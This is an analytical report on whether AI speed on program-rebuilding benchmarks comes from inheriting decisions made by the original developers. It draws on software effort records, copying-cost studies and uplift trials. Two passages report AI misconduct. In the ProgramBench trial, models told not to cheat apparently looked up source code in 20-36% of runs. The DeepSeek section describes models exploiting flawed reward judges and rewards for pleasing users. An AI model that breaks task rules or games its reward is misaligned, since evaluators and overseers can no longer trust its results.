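The choice of programs affected scores much more than the written document did. Without the extra stage, GPT-5.5 passed 74% of the tests for programs that ProgramBench labels easy and 31% for those it labels hard, with the same inputs, rules and scoring. That gap is 43 points, while the document added six. A benchmark that supplies less information could therefore have lower scores just because its programs are harder. To isolate the effect of the specification, an experimenter would have to have the same model reimplement the same programs twice, once with the running program and once with only documents, and keep the budget and tests fixed. *SpecFirst* comes closest to this because it holds the programs,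 tests and coding agent constant, but it varies how the AI gathers the specification, not how much of it is available.

### Remembered source code

MirrorCode and ProgramBench both use open-source programs, whose code was probably in the models' training data. If a model had memorised gotree's source, it would in effect have been translating that code, which is easier than working out a program from its behaviour, and some of the 14 hours would measure recall.

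Epoch AI screened its programs for signs that models had memorised them. AI rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did. If the screen works, memorisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for success, though it may still make success quicker or more likely. The screen may miss some memorisation, because a model can remember how a function works without being able to repeat its text.

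Yang and colleagues tried to make recall less useful by requiring the AI to write in a different programming language from the original. The two most recent Opus models did worse, all three GPT models improved, and the rest hardly changed. This is some evidence against verbatim copying as the main explanation, although a model that remembers a program's logic can express it in another language. Carlini's compiler seems to be an example, since it is written in Rust but contains an oddly named instruction from LLVM, which is written in C++.

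The length and layout of the rebuilt programs are stronger evidence against recitation. Among versions that passed at least three-quarters of their tests, the median length was 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals. Most had one to three code files, while the originals typically had 15. Some of the difference in length may be due to missing features, but a model reciting code would probably have kept the original layout.

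In another trial, Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat. A panel of AI judges flagged 20% to 36% of the three stronger models' runs for cheating, mostly for looking up the source code. The judges often disagreed, so these rates are rough. Still, models that had memorized the code would have had less need to look it up.

Verbatim recall therefore seems to explain only a small part of these results, and familiarity with common designs probably explains more. This does not always make the results less useful for forecasting AI research, because having read similar code also helps an AI implement a published training method. That familiarity would help less with a method that nobody has published.

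### Learning an application from its screen

SWE-Recreation also withholds the documentation. An agent has to work out what a website or Android app does by looking at screenshots, clicking or tapping, and typing, and then build a copy. Xu and colleagues assembled 54 applications, including Trello, Google Maps and Minesweeper, and wrote a hidden checklist for each by using it with help from a model. A typical requirement might be that a user can create an item, find it in another view and still see it after a restart.

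The scoring is in some respects more lenient than on the other two benchmarks. The copy doesn't have to look like the original, and Xu and colleagues left out functions that a single machine can't reproduce, such as payments and collaboration between users. A separate model operates each copy and awards full, half, quarter or no credit for each requirement.

Five AI systems attempted 42 of the applications once each. The best, which used the model Kimi K3, earned 0.53 of the available credit and fully reproduced 23% of the requirements. Opus 4.8 came last, earning 0.28 of the credit and fully reproducing 5% of the requirements.

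To see whether agents had failed to find a function or had found it and failed to build it, Xu and colleagues had a model inspect images from the exploration and mark which functions each agent had reached. The measure is rough because the model saw only a sample of the images and could count a function as reached when the agent had merely opened the right menu. By this measure, the DeepSeek system and GPT-6-Sol both reached about 35% of the functions, but DeepSeek earned 0.47 of the credit overall and GPT-6-Sol 0.35. On the functions they had reached, they averaged 0.56 and 0.45, so most of the difference between them probably came from how well they built the functions. Kimi K3 earned only 0.60 on functions it had reached, so more thorough exploration alone would not have brought it close to full credit.

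Poor exploration was still a serious problem. Opus 4.8 stopped exploring after an average of 59 actions and 25 minutes, although the benchmark allowed it to continue for much longer. On the web applications, all five systems did worst on automation, such as rules that make an application act by itself, and earned only 0.06 of the credit. The inspecting model found no sign that any agent had reached these features. Like the hidden requirements of Anthropic's Messages API, they were present in the original, but a builder could learn of them only by triggering them.

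Many of the applications are famous, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the live applications may have appeared in training data. The agents may therefore have known a good deal about them before taking the first screenshot. An agent that already knows what Trello does can get part of the specification from memory instead of the screen, so an unfamiliar application would be a stricter test.

Agents in ProgramBench have to learn what the original program does, which Yang and colleagues describe as discovering a specification. But people had already decided every behaviour the agents find, and the original program contains the right answer to every test. The same is true of SWE-Recreation, and of tests in which AI reproduces published research results. All three benchmarks leave the design to the AI, so they measure more than how fast it writes code, but none of them measures discovery.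 MirrorCode and ProgramBench also penalise improvements, because a test based on the original's output would count a corrected bug as a mistake. The people who wrote the original programs risked spending months on something nobody wanted, and agents on these benchmarks don't face that risk.

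## How software effort divides between deciding and building

Calendar dates cannot show how much of Bun's five years went into deciding what Bun should be. Records of working hours should be more informative. Software managers have collected them for decades to plan budgets, usually sorting the hours into phases such as requirements, design, coding and testing. If the phase names were reliable, a rebuilder would inherit the requirements share of the effort, plus the design share if they also had the source code.

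### The published shares

The best-known rule of thumb comes from *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), in which Brooks advised managers to give a third of the schedule to planning, a sixth to coding and half to testing. The rule divides calendar time, not labour, and Brooks based it on his experience as a manager. He thought a third was barely enough time for a solid specification and too little for research into new techniques as well. A team that had to find out whether its central idea worked would need longer.

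COCOMO, a family of formulas that the software engineer Barry Boehm introduced in 1981, estimates a project's labour mainly from the number of lines of code it will deliver. The manual for the second version (USC Center for Software Engineering, 2000) also divides that labour among phases. The table gives the manual's figures for a very small program and for one about the size of Bun, both of average difficulty. The four middle phases add up to 100%, and the first and last phases are counted on top of that.

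| Phase | 2,000 lines | 512,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Plans and requirements (extra) | 7% | 7% |
| Overall design | 17% | 17% |
| Detailed design | 27% | 23% |
| Coding and testing of single units | 37% | 29% |
| Integration and testing | 19% | 31% |
| Installation and training (extra) | 12% | 12% |

At both sizes, about two-fifths of the labour comes before coding. In large programs, more of the labour goes to fitting the parts together and less to coding. Jones, in *Estimating Software Costs*, describes a much steeper decline in coding's share, from about 60% of effort in programs under 1,000 lines to often below 15% in systems of more than a million. The rest includes management, user manuals and a great deal of testing, so not all of it is deciding.

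These percentages rest on less evidence than their wide use suggests. The USC Center calls its phase shares provisional because too few projects had supplied data, and it took most of the figures in the table from Boehm's 1981 book. It chose a second set, for projects that build in repeated rounds, to agree with textbooks on the Rational Unified Process, a commercial development method. The method's best-known chart shows how effort on each kind of work rises and falls during a project. *Architecture design in global and model-centric software development* (Heijstek, 2012) reports that the chart was an educated guess by Philippe Kruchten, one of the method's developers, though many people believe it summarises real projects. Kruchten recalled a reader who asked for a large copy so that he could measure the areas under the curves and use them to estimate projects.

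The Shape of Code's *Huge effort data-set for project phases* (2017) notes that research papers usually reuse effort figures from earlier papers, and that those with their own data often cover only about half a dozen projects. The post describes a Chinese collection of 2,570 small projects, roughly ten times as many as all the public data combined. None of the obvious statistical distributions fitted every phase well. The post adds that safety-critical projects tend to put a lot of effort into requirements and testing, while projects in fast-moving markets put more into coding and deployment.

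In 2008 Yang, He and colleagues, including COCOMO's creator, Barry Boehm, compared how 75 Chinese industry projects divided effort among phases with COCOMO's recommendations. The effects of program size and team size on the coding and testing shares were partly consistent with the model, but the shares for requirements, design and the final handover to users deviated considerably. COCOMO's figures are therefore least dependable for requirements and design, the phases that matter most for estimating how much work a rebuilder inherits.

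### Decisions made outside their phase

A phase is a period of time in which people do several kinds of work. Most companies record hours by date, so they count everything a programmer does between the design review and the start of testing as coding. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center also asked its programmers to report each week what kinds of work they had done, which makes it possible to compare the two ways of counting.

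Zelkowitz (1988), in *Resource Utilization during Software Development*, compared the effort spent in each phase with the effort spent on each activity for 13 Goddard programs that supported spacecraft flights. The programs averaged about 58,000 lines of Fortran and 89 person-months of work. The coding phase took 49% of the effort, but coding itself took only 30%. Design work took 26%, slightly more than the 22% spent in the design phase, but only 49% of that work took place during the design phase. Another 34% took place during coding, and 17% during testing, when the design was supposed to be finished.

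Testing may lead to more design work because a programmer misunderstood the design, because the design cannot meet the requirements, or because the requirements were wrong. Only the last involves finding out what the program should do, and the Goddard records do not separate the three causes. But in about a third of the projects, roughly a tenth or more of the design work came during the final acceptance tests, which a separate team based on what the program was meant to do. At least some of that work probably came from discovering that the original request needed to change.

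COCOMO makes a similar allowance for requirements. Its manual divides the labour of each phase among activities, so one can add up the requirements work wherever it falls. For a program of 128,000 lines and average difficulty, requirements analysis takes 45% of the requirements phase, 12.5% of overall design, 4% of detailed design and coding, and 2.5% of integration and testing. Weighting these by the size of each phase gives

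0.45 × 7 + 0.125 × 17 + 0.04 × 55 + 0.025 × 28 ≈ 8.2,

in units where the main development work is 100. The requirements phase accounts for only 3.2 of those units. By COCOMO's own figures, then, about three-fifths of the work on requirements happens after the phase named for it has ended. These are planning defaults and not measurements, but they point the same way as the Goddard records.

One of the four industrial projects for which Heijstek had detailed hour records shows how this can happen. The requirements for an online shop for an educational client changed and grew so much that the team began writing code in the same room as the testers, designers and end users. Effort on analysis and design was still near a peak around week 40 of about 50. Hours for the last ten weeks are missing because the team was too rushed to log them. It would be hard to say how much of the coding was also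 specification. A user who looks at a half-finished page and asks for something different has changed the specification, but the programmer who makes the change will probably record the hour as implementation.

Hour records also include work that is neither deciding nor building. At Goddard, 29% of the effort went into what Zelkowitz calls "other" activities, including company meetings, training, travel and documentation. An AI that rebuilds such a program does not have to repeat the meetings, and it benefits only from the decisions people made in them. A speed ratio that uses the whole original effort therefore credits the AI with work that its task never included.

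### Discarded versions and later maintenance

Even a perfect breakdown of hours by activity would miss some of the effort of deciding what to build, because teams learn what they want partly by building the wrong thing. Hours spent on a version they later abandon are recorded as coding and testing. Someone who reimplements the final version benefits from what the team learned without having to write the abandoned code.

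The *COCOMO Reference Manual* defines a parameter called breakage, the percentage of code thrown away because requirements changed. A manager has to supply the number because it differs from project to project. If a team writes 120,000 lines and delivers 100,000, one line in six never reaches the user, and someone who measured only the finished program couldn't tell that those lines had existed.

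Some discarded work is much larger than that. In one NASA experiment that Zelkowitz describes, a team wrote a prototype to help settle the requirements for a program. It had 33,000 lines of executable Fortran and took 93 months of labour, slightly more than the average for a whole project in the Goddard records. The prototype could count as requirements work, since that was its purpose, or as a separate development project, since the team designed, coded and tested it like any other. If the final program took as much labour as an average Goddard project, counting the prototype as requirements work would put the requirements share above 50%, while counting it as a separate project would leave the share at its usual level. Brooks had advised managers in *The Mythical Man-Month* to plan on throwing their first version away, so such waste was normal, at least in his experience.

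The amount of deciding also depends on how much people agree on at the start. The USC Center estimates that a project's opening phase, in which the people involved settle its goals, can add 2% to 15% to the labour of development. In its 2% example, which closely resembles a rebuild, the sponsors already agree that they want to move well-defined existing functions to a new technical structure known to be feasible. In its 15% example, the sponsors start out disagreeing about what they want. The difference of 13 percentage points is one estimate of how much labour prior agreement saves, but it covers only the opening phase and not later decisions.

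The specification continues to grow after release as users report problems and ask for changes. By default, COCOMO allocates 12% of maintenance labour to requirements and 17% to design, compared with 11% and 19% over the original project. Ten years of maintenance would thus greatly increase the hours spent deciding but barely change the share of total hours they represent. *An Empirical Analysis on Distribution Patterns of Software Maintenance Effort* (2008), a USC white paper, suggests that this share eventually falls. In one product with nine versions, work on requirements and design stayed heavy through the third version, and later versions concentrated on code and testing.

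The Goddard programs have the best records of what programmers did each week, but they provide little evidence about this stage. Many of the spacecraft they served lasted between six months and three years, so the software had unusually little time to age. The programs in ProgramBench, by contrast, have a median history of nearly eight years.

### A low and a high estimate

No study directly measures what share of a program's original effort a later rebuilder does not have to repeat. The available figures support only a range, and its width depends on assumptions that the records are not enough to confirm or rule out.

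The estimate starts from COCOMO's second set of default shares, which is for projects built in repeated rounds, because that set divides the work by activity over the whole project. The USC Center describes its default shares as "a stimulus to thought, and not as a substitute for thought". Of the 118 units of labour in the set, 13 go to requirements, 22 to design, 32 to implementation, 24 to assessment (which covers testing and reviews), and the other 27 to management, development tools and deployment.

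In the first case, a rebuilder has a running program and its tests but no source code, as in MirrorCode. The low estimate assumes that this rebuilder inherits only the requirements work. This means assuming that all the original code was useful, that the tests took almost no effort to write, and that all the management would have to be repeated. The inherited work is then 13 of 118 units of effort, or 11%. COCOMO's older phase model, which the previous calculation used, would give about 8%.

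The high estimate changes three of these assumptions:

- A third of the effort on design, implementation and assessment went into versions that the team later discarded or replaced because it had learned something.
- Half of the remaining assessment effort went into devising tests that the rebuilder now receives.
- Management, tools and deployment supported inherited and uninherited work in proportion, so the rebuilder inherits the same share of them as of everything else.

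The share then rises to 52%. The one-third figure for discarded work is a guess. The NASA prototype shows that an individual project can discard more, and a team that knew exactly what it wanted might have discarded almost nothing.

A rebuilder with the source code, as in the translation of Bun, inherits more of the original work. The low estimate for this case counts the requirements and all of the design work as inherited. The high estimate keeps the three assumptions above and also assumes that half of the implementation effort that was not discarded went into working out detailed logic, which a translator can read from the source. Each column of the table shows how many units of the original labour the rebuilder inherits.

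| Activity | Original labour | Running program, low | Running program, high | Source code, low | Source code, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Design | 22 | 0 | 7 | 22 | 22 |
| Implementation | 32 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 21 |
| Assessment | 24 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Management, tools, deployment | 27 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 21 |
| Total | 118 | 13 | 61 | 35 | 93 |
| Share inherited | | 11% | 52% | 30% | 79% |

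The low estimates are probably too low. They hold only if the team never built anything it later replaced, which is hard to reconcile with the Goddard records or Brooks's advice. The high estimates may be too high because they leave out the effort of acquiring inherited knowledge. A rebuilder still has to learn what the original program does, as Anthropic's engineers did with the Messages API.

If the work a rebuilder doesn't inherit would take people as long the second time as the first, these shares show how much a speed ratio based on the original effort overstates the like-for-like ratio. The overstatement is a factor of 1.1 to about 2 for a rebuilder with only the running program, and 1.4 to nearly 5 for one with the source code. Adjusting for source code would reduce Bun's ratio of 170 to between about 120 and about 36. The lower figure is close to the 33 based on Sumner's guess about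 a translation by hand. This is mildly encouraging, but both figures rest on guesses, and the 170 compares calendar times rather than labour.

Inherited work accounts for almost four-fifths of Bun's ratio on the high estimate and less than a third on the low one. Even on the high estimate, the rebuilder must still do a fifth of the original labour, and an AI that does several years' worth of labour in days is still very fast when its speed ratio is divided by five. For finished programs like these, inherited decisions may explain most of a large ratio, but they would not bring it close to one unless far more work was discarded than the high estimate assumes.

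The records above predate AI coding tools, which may already have changed how new projects divide their time. The records are fairly suitable here because GCC, most of the ProgramBench programs and the first versions of Bun also predate those tools, but the records would be a poor guide to a project started today. If AI reduced implementation from 32 units to 3 and left everything else unchanged, requirements and design would rise from 30% of the total to 39%. Someone rebuilding that project would therefore inherit a larger share of the original effort, although the total effort would be smaller.

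All of these estimates also leave out projects that never produced a program worth rebuilding. Suppose every successful project followed one failed attempt of the same size, which taught the successful team what to avoid. Counting the failure doubles the original effort, and the rebuilder inherits everything that was added. For a rebuilder with a running program, the low estimate of the inherited share rises from 11% to 56% and the high one from 52% to 76%. With nine such failures per success, even the low estimate exceeds 90%. Hour records from completed projects don't show which of these cases is closest to the truth.

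## What it costs to build a known thing a second time

Records of hours worked cover only the first build, so they don't directly show how much a finished design saves. The costs of copying a rival's product, or of building the same specification several times, are better evidence. Most of these cases predate AI coding tools, so they can show how much inherited decisions save when the builder doesn't also work faster.

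### Copies of manufactured products

*Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), by the economist Edwin Mansfield with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, made the first comparison between the cost of copying a product and the cost of the original innovation. They collected figures on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States, as Mansfield describes in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. Other firms had already legally copied 34 of them. For the other 14, the innovating firm estimated what a copy would cost, and it may have exaggerated the difficulty. On average, copying cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long.

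These ratios probably understate what a copier of software would save, because they cover every expense up to the product's launch, including factories, equipment and the start of manufacturing and marketing. Knowing how a rival's drug works doesn't make the factory much cheaper. Suppose factory and launch costs made up 40% of the innovator's total and the copier had to pay them again in full. Without those costs, the copier would spend 25 units to the innovator's 60, a ratio of 0.42 instead of 0.65. If they made up only 20%, the ratio would be 0.56. Software needs no factory, although moving users to a new version can be expensive, as Anthropic found with its Messages API.

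The average also hides large differences between products. For about half of them, the cost ratio was either below 0.40 or above 0.90, so the average would often be far off for a single product. For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, even though the copy was no better than the original. In many of these cases, the innovator had know-how from years of making related products, which patents do not disclose and rivals could not easily obtain. Patents added relatively little to the cost of copying. Firms estimated a median increase of 11%, so most of what a copier spent went to developing and launching the product.

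A larger survey had similar results, though it relies on opinion. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, received answers from 650 research managers in 130 lines of business. They asked what it would typically cost to duplicate a competitor's innovation, as a percentage of the competitor's R&D spending, and how long it would take. The table gives the median line of business for each kind of new product.

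| New product | Cost of duplicating it | Time needed | Lines of business, out of 127, where a copy would cost more than the original or could not be made in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major, patented | 76–100% | 1–3 years | 42 |
| Major, unpatented | 51–75% | 1–3 years | 11 |
| Typical, patented | 51–75% | 1–3 years | 11 |
| Typical, unpatented | 26–50% | 6–12 months | 5 |

The rows for unpatented products are the better guide to software, since most people who rebuild a program don't have to work around a patent. Judging by them, a copier saves between a quarter and three-quarters of the original cost, and more on routine products than on major ones. Managers in the same industry disagreed so much about costs that the differences between industries were not statistically significant at the 1% level, so the brackets are best treated as rough expert judgement.

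Levin and colleagues also asked how firms learn about a rival's technology. Managers rated taking the product apart at 4.8 out of 7 for learning about new products, but only 4.1 for learning about new manufacturing processes. Similarly, it is much easier to see what a running program does than how it is designed. The managers rated independent research highest, so even a firm following a competitor seems to expect to work out a good deal for itself.

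### One specification, several builders

Famous software rebuilds are poor evidence of how much work copying takes, because the people who made them did more than copy. Antirez recalls that Stallman asked the GNU volunteers to make each tool recognisably different from the Unix original, for instance by making it faster or adding features, partly as a defence against lawsuits. It is also hard to tell how much the rebuilders gained from earlier systems. Linus Torvalds knew the source code of Minix, a small system modelled on Unix, when he wrote Linux, and Andrew Tanenbaum had studied Unix's source code before he wrote Minix.

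Experiments in which several teams work from the same document give cleaner evidence. They show how much work is left once the document exists and how much that work varies between teams, but they don't measure the effort of writing the document.

In the most realistic of these experiments, Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus paid four Norwegian companies to build the same web system, a database of research studies, from an 11-page specification. Their 2009 paper, *Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering*, describes teams of similar size and experience using the same programming language. None of the companies knew who the others were. The most expensive company charged 6.4 times as much as the cheapest.

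That figure exaggerates the usual spread, because the researchers deliberately chose companies with very different prices. But the bids from all 35 companies also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about two-thirds of the average bid. That is roughly three times the relative variation in bids for Norwegian road projects of similar value.

Prices are also an unreliable measure of labour. One company underestimated the job so badly that its manager considered cancelling halfway through, but the company finished the work to its usual standard and absorbed the loss. The cheapest company needed 155 hours of the client's time, while the others needed between 85 and 108. With those hours counted at €60 each, the most expensive system cost 3.4 times as much as the cheapest, instead of 6.4 times. The client spent some of this time clarifying requirements, even though all the companies had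 considered the specification good.

The cheapest system was also unreliable and hard to maintain. But paying more did not guarantee quality. One of the better-funded companies produced an overcomplicated design that two outside experts also judged hard to maintain. The specification defined what users could do but not how the program should be structured, and the four companies chose very different structures. An estimate of how long "a human" would take to rebuild a program therefore has to state how good the result must be, including qualities that tests of its output would not reveal.

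Differences between individual programmers are larger still. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported on 27 students who each wrote a program to decide whether radar readings showed an incoming missile. The researchers had already corrected ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment had exposed. Each student also received 15 sample inputs with the right answers. The table summarises the hours that 26 of the students reported.

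| Activity | Shortest | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the specification | 1 | 5.4 | 35 |
| Designing and writing the program | 4 | 15.7 | 50 |
| Debugging and testing | 4 | 26.6 | 70 |

The averages add up to about 48 hours. If an AI did the same job in one hour, its speed ratio would be 48 against the average student, but could be anywhere from 9 to 155 against an individual student. These limits assume that one student was fastest at everything and another was slowest at everything, so the true range was probably narrower. Even so, a ratio based on one person's time could easily be several times too high or too low. The range in Epoch AI's estimate for rebuilding gotree, 2 to 17 weeks, is about as wide as the variation between real programmers.

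Debugging and testing took 56% of the average student's time, although somebody else had already debugged the specification. The students had only 15 examples to check their work against. With a reference program, they could have found many of their mistakes sooner. Reading took 11%, which is one measure of the time needed to acquire inherited knowledge. The high estimates in the previous section left this time out. Acquiring that knowledge would take longer for a program with decades of undocumented behaviour.

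In a million random tests, six of the 27 finished programs never failed, and all were correct more than 99% of the time. Knight and Leveson mainly wanted to know whether different people make different mistakes, because an aircraft or a reactor could then run several versions and use the majority answer. But the programs often failed on the same inputs. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 127 would be expected if failures were independent.

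AI agents show the same tendency. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. Of the programs produced, 48 passed an initial 200 tests, and the agents had no chance to repair the rest. On 429 of a million inputs, at least two of the 48 failed together, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

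Common training data could explain why the AI versions resembled one another, but not why the students' versions did, so at least part of the problem seems to lie in the task. A document that people corrected in the 1980s still misled builders in 2026, and it took a trusted reference program to expose their errors. Shared misreadings also limit an inexpensive way of checking an AI rebuild, which is to have several agents build the program separately and accept whatever they agree on. A vote among three versions cut the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131, but it could not catch a misreading that at least two of the three shared.

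### DeepSeek's pursuit of o1

AI companies also follow one another's work. OpenAI announced o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on September 12, 2024. The company disclosed that it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, but it did not publish the details. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which works in a similar way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, reports scores close to those of OpenAI's December version of o1. R1 scored 71.5 to o1's 75.7 on graduate-level science questions and 65.9 to 63.4 on a programming test, but it was well behind on factual recall, with 30.1 to 47.0.

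DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, but the work behind R1 took longer than that. DeepSeek's researchers had described GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1, early that year, before anyone outside OpenAI had seen o1. By late November, DeepSeek was reporting that a preview model beat o1-preview in mathematics.

DeepSeek started with a target it knew was reachable, published research about language models, and its own base model, DeepSeek-V3. It may also have trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. David Sacks, the US president's adviser on AI, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" of this, but Fortune (2025) noted that he gave no details. DeepSeek later told the referees of its paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the base model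 had been trained on text from the web, including any AI-written text there, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. One of the referees, Lewis Tunstall, could not rule out distillation but thought that other laboratories' replications showed the method could work without it. His reading seems more likely, since the replications are public, unlike Sacks's evidence.

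DeepSeek had to work out the recipe itself. For each question, GRPO has the model write a group of answers, here 16, and scores each against the group's average, whereas an older method, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to predict the scores. DeepSeek used fixed rules to reward correct final answers in mathematics and code, because at scale the model learned to exploit the flaws of any neural network that judged it. This training alone raised a first version's score on a US mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. That version mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning and was hard to read, so DeepSeek added a small set of readable examples, a reward for keeping to one language and further rounds of training.

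DeepSeek tried rewarding each step of the reasoning and also tried a form of tree search, which explores many possible continuations of an answer, but both attempts failed. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research projects reach their results, reports that the company gave up on rewarding steps because it was hard to define a step and to tell whether one was correct, and because a model that judged the steps was open to the same exploitation as before. OpenAI may have learned all this earlier, but DeepSeek could not read about it anywhere.

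The widely quoted cost of R1 leaves this work out. *DeepSeek-R1* gives $294,000 for the final training runs and some data preparation, which took 147,000 hours of chip time at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It gives no cost for the pilot experiments with a smaller model, the abandoned attempts or the researchers' salaries. Scientific American reports that the base model cost about another $6 million, and DeepSeek started with 10,000 advanced chips, according to UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*.

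OpenAI has not published what o1 cost, but outsiders estimate that rival models cost tens of millions of dollars. If o1 cost $30 million, R1's final training cost 1% as much, and R1 together with its base model cost 21% as much. Neither percentage measures what DeepSeek saved by coming second, because part of the difference comes from DeepSeek's own engineering, including a training algorithm that doesn't need a second model.

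Those who followed DeepSeek had much more to work from, because it published its method. For example, *DeepSeek-R1* reports that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when one setting had its usual value of 0.95, but nearly matched it at 1.0. DeepSeek needed a series of training runs to learn this, but a reader of the paper can start with the better value. The paper also warns that training for too long on a reward for pleasing users leads the model to exploit that reward, which is why DeepSeek used it only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. DeepSeek itself had a competitor's scores and a general idea of the approach, so its work was close to the row with only a numerical score in the first section's ladder of tasks. Reproducing R1 today is close to the row with documents, because the laboratory has a written recipe.

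### The size of the saving

The manufacturing studies best match a rebuilder who has a running program but no source code, since a copier can usually buy and examine the product but not the plans. Mansfield's average implies a saving of 35%, or somewhat more than half if factories and launch costs were 40% of the total and are excluded. The survey implies savings of 25% to 49% for major unpatented products and 50% to 74% for typical ones. The hour records gave an inherited share of 11% to 52% for the same kind of rebuilder. The two kinds of evidence agree fairly well if the true share is in the upper part of that range. This fits the earlier suspicion that the low estimates were too low.

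The two methods agree only loosely, since their ranges are wide enough to overlap even if one method were rather inaccurate. Both also leave out failed projects. DeepSeek's abandoned attempts show that failures can also occur within a successful research project, and a follower repeats some of them unless the leader publishes them.

A saving of one-third means that a speed ratio based on the original effort is 1.5 times too high, and a saving of three-quarters makes it 4 times too high. So for finished products, the correction for inherited decisions is moderate. The choice of human to compare with can matter more. Anda and colleagues calculated how much programming time varied across 80 versions of another small program, and their result implies a standard deviation of about 1.15 times the average. With that much variation, even the mean of ten programmers' times would have a standard error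 of more than a third of the average. Neither Sumner's year for translating Bun by hand nor the weeks allowed for gotree is based on even one timed human attempt.

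## Uplift trials compared by how settled the task was

Uplift trials time people at work, unlike the estimates for Bun and gotree. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, or randomly select which tasks people do with it, and compare how long the work takes. The two groups should then differ only in AI use and by chance, and a 95% confidence interval shows roughly how much chance could have affected the result. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who work on such studies. They value the method because it measures what an AI does for its users, whereas most evaluations compare one AI system with another.

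If AI is fast mainly because other people have already made the decisions, uplift should be largest on fully specified tasks and fall as more is left to decide. The trials can be ordered by how fully the task was specified, though they also differ in other ways. Most of them report changes in time rather than speed, and a 20% reduction in time is a 25% increase in speed.

### A toy web server with twelve tests

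The oldest trial also had the most fully specified task. In May and June 2022, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers to write a small web server in JavaScript (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). The program had to read a request as text and return the right response: the contents of a file if it existed, error 404 if it didn't, 400 if the request was invalid, and 405 for any request type other than GET. The instructions even specified the line breaks. Participants could see twelve tests and run them as often as they liked, and timing stopped when all twelve passed.

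The trial randomly assigned 45 of the programmers to use GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as they type and then ran on an early OpenAI model. The other 50 could search the web as usual. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the others 161, a saving of 56%. The confidence interval runs from 21% to 89%, which corresponds to working 1.3 to 9 times as fast. Such a wide interval is unsurprising with 35 finishers in each group, given how much programmers differ in speed.

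The comparison leaves out people who did not finish, 10 with Copilot and 15 without it. If most of them were slow, the trial understates Copilot's advantage. Peng and colleagues also report that less experienced programmers gained more, but the evidence falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

This task was almost pure reimplementation. The rules for web requests had been public for decades, and any model trained on public code had probably seen many small servers like this one. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* and add that most software work is nothing like this task.

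### Trials inside companies

Becker and colleagues also summarise earlier trials, including two that used company employees. At Google, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave engineers a task that the researchers had devised, and those with AI took 21% less time. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) ran three field experiments with developers doing their normal jobs. Those with AI produced 26% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague reviews before accepting. If the requests were the same size, that equals 21% less time per request.

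Becker and colleagues cite both results without intervals, so the two may agree by coincidence. Google's measure is also more reliable than a count of pull requests. Its engineers all did the same task, with or without AI, while developers can raise a pull request count by splitting the same work into smaller pieces, which AI might encourage. Another field trial found a 55% gain in lines of code, but that measure is even less reliable because AI often writes longer code for the same job.

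METR's trial shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Its developers took 19% longer with AI, but they also wrote 47% more code for each hour they had expected the task to take, or about 24% more per hour actually worked (1.47/1.19). The increase in code was not statistically significant, but a researcher who counted only lines of code could have reported a gain of about a quarter.

### Experienced developers in their own projects

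METR ran that trial in early 2025, using real work in open-source projects. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had contributed to their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged over a million lines of code. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, divided them into pieces of two hours or less, and forecast how long each piece would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each piece, whether they could use AI. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

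Randomising tasks instead of people has an advantage here. Every developer works both with and without AI, so differences in skill between developers matter much less than in the web-server trial. Differences between tasks still matter, and Becker and colleagues allow for them with the regression

log *T* = α + β·*AI* + δ·log *F*,

where *T* is the time a task took, *F* is the developer's forecast for doing it without AI, and *AI* is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI and 0 if it didn't. The effect of AI on time is e^β − 1. Over 246 tasks this came to 19% more time, with an interval from 2% to 39% more. The raw averages differ by 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be harder.

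The interval only just excludes zero, and one of the other methods that Becker and colleagues tried gives a somewhat wider one, so the evidence that AI slowed these developers down is moderate. The evidence against the large gain that people had expected is much stronger. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of 39% and 38% respectively. The developers predicted 24%, and after finishing they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. In the web-server trial, participants guessed a gain of 35%, well below the measured one. Self-reports can be wrong in either direction, which makes it hard to interpret the median threefold speed-up that participants reported in a survey by METR (2026).

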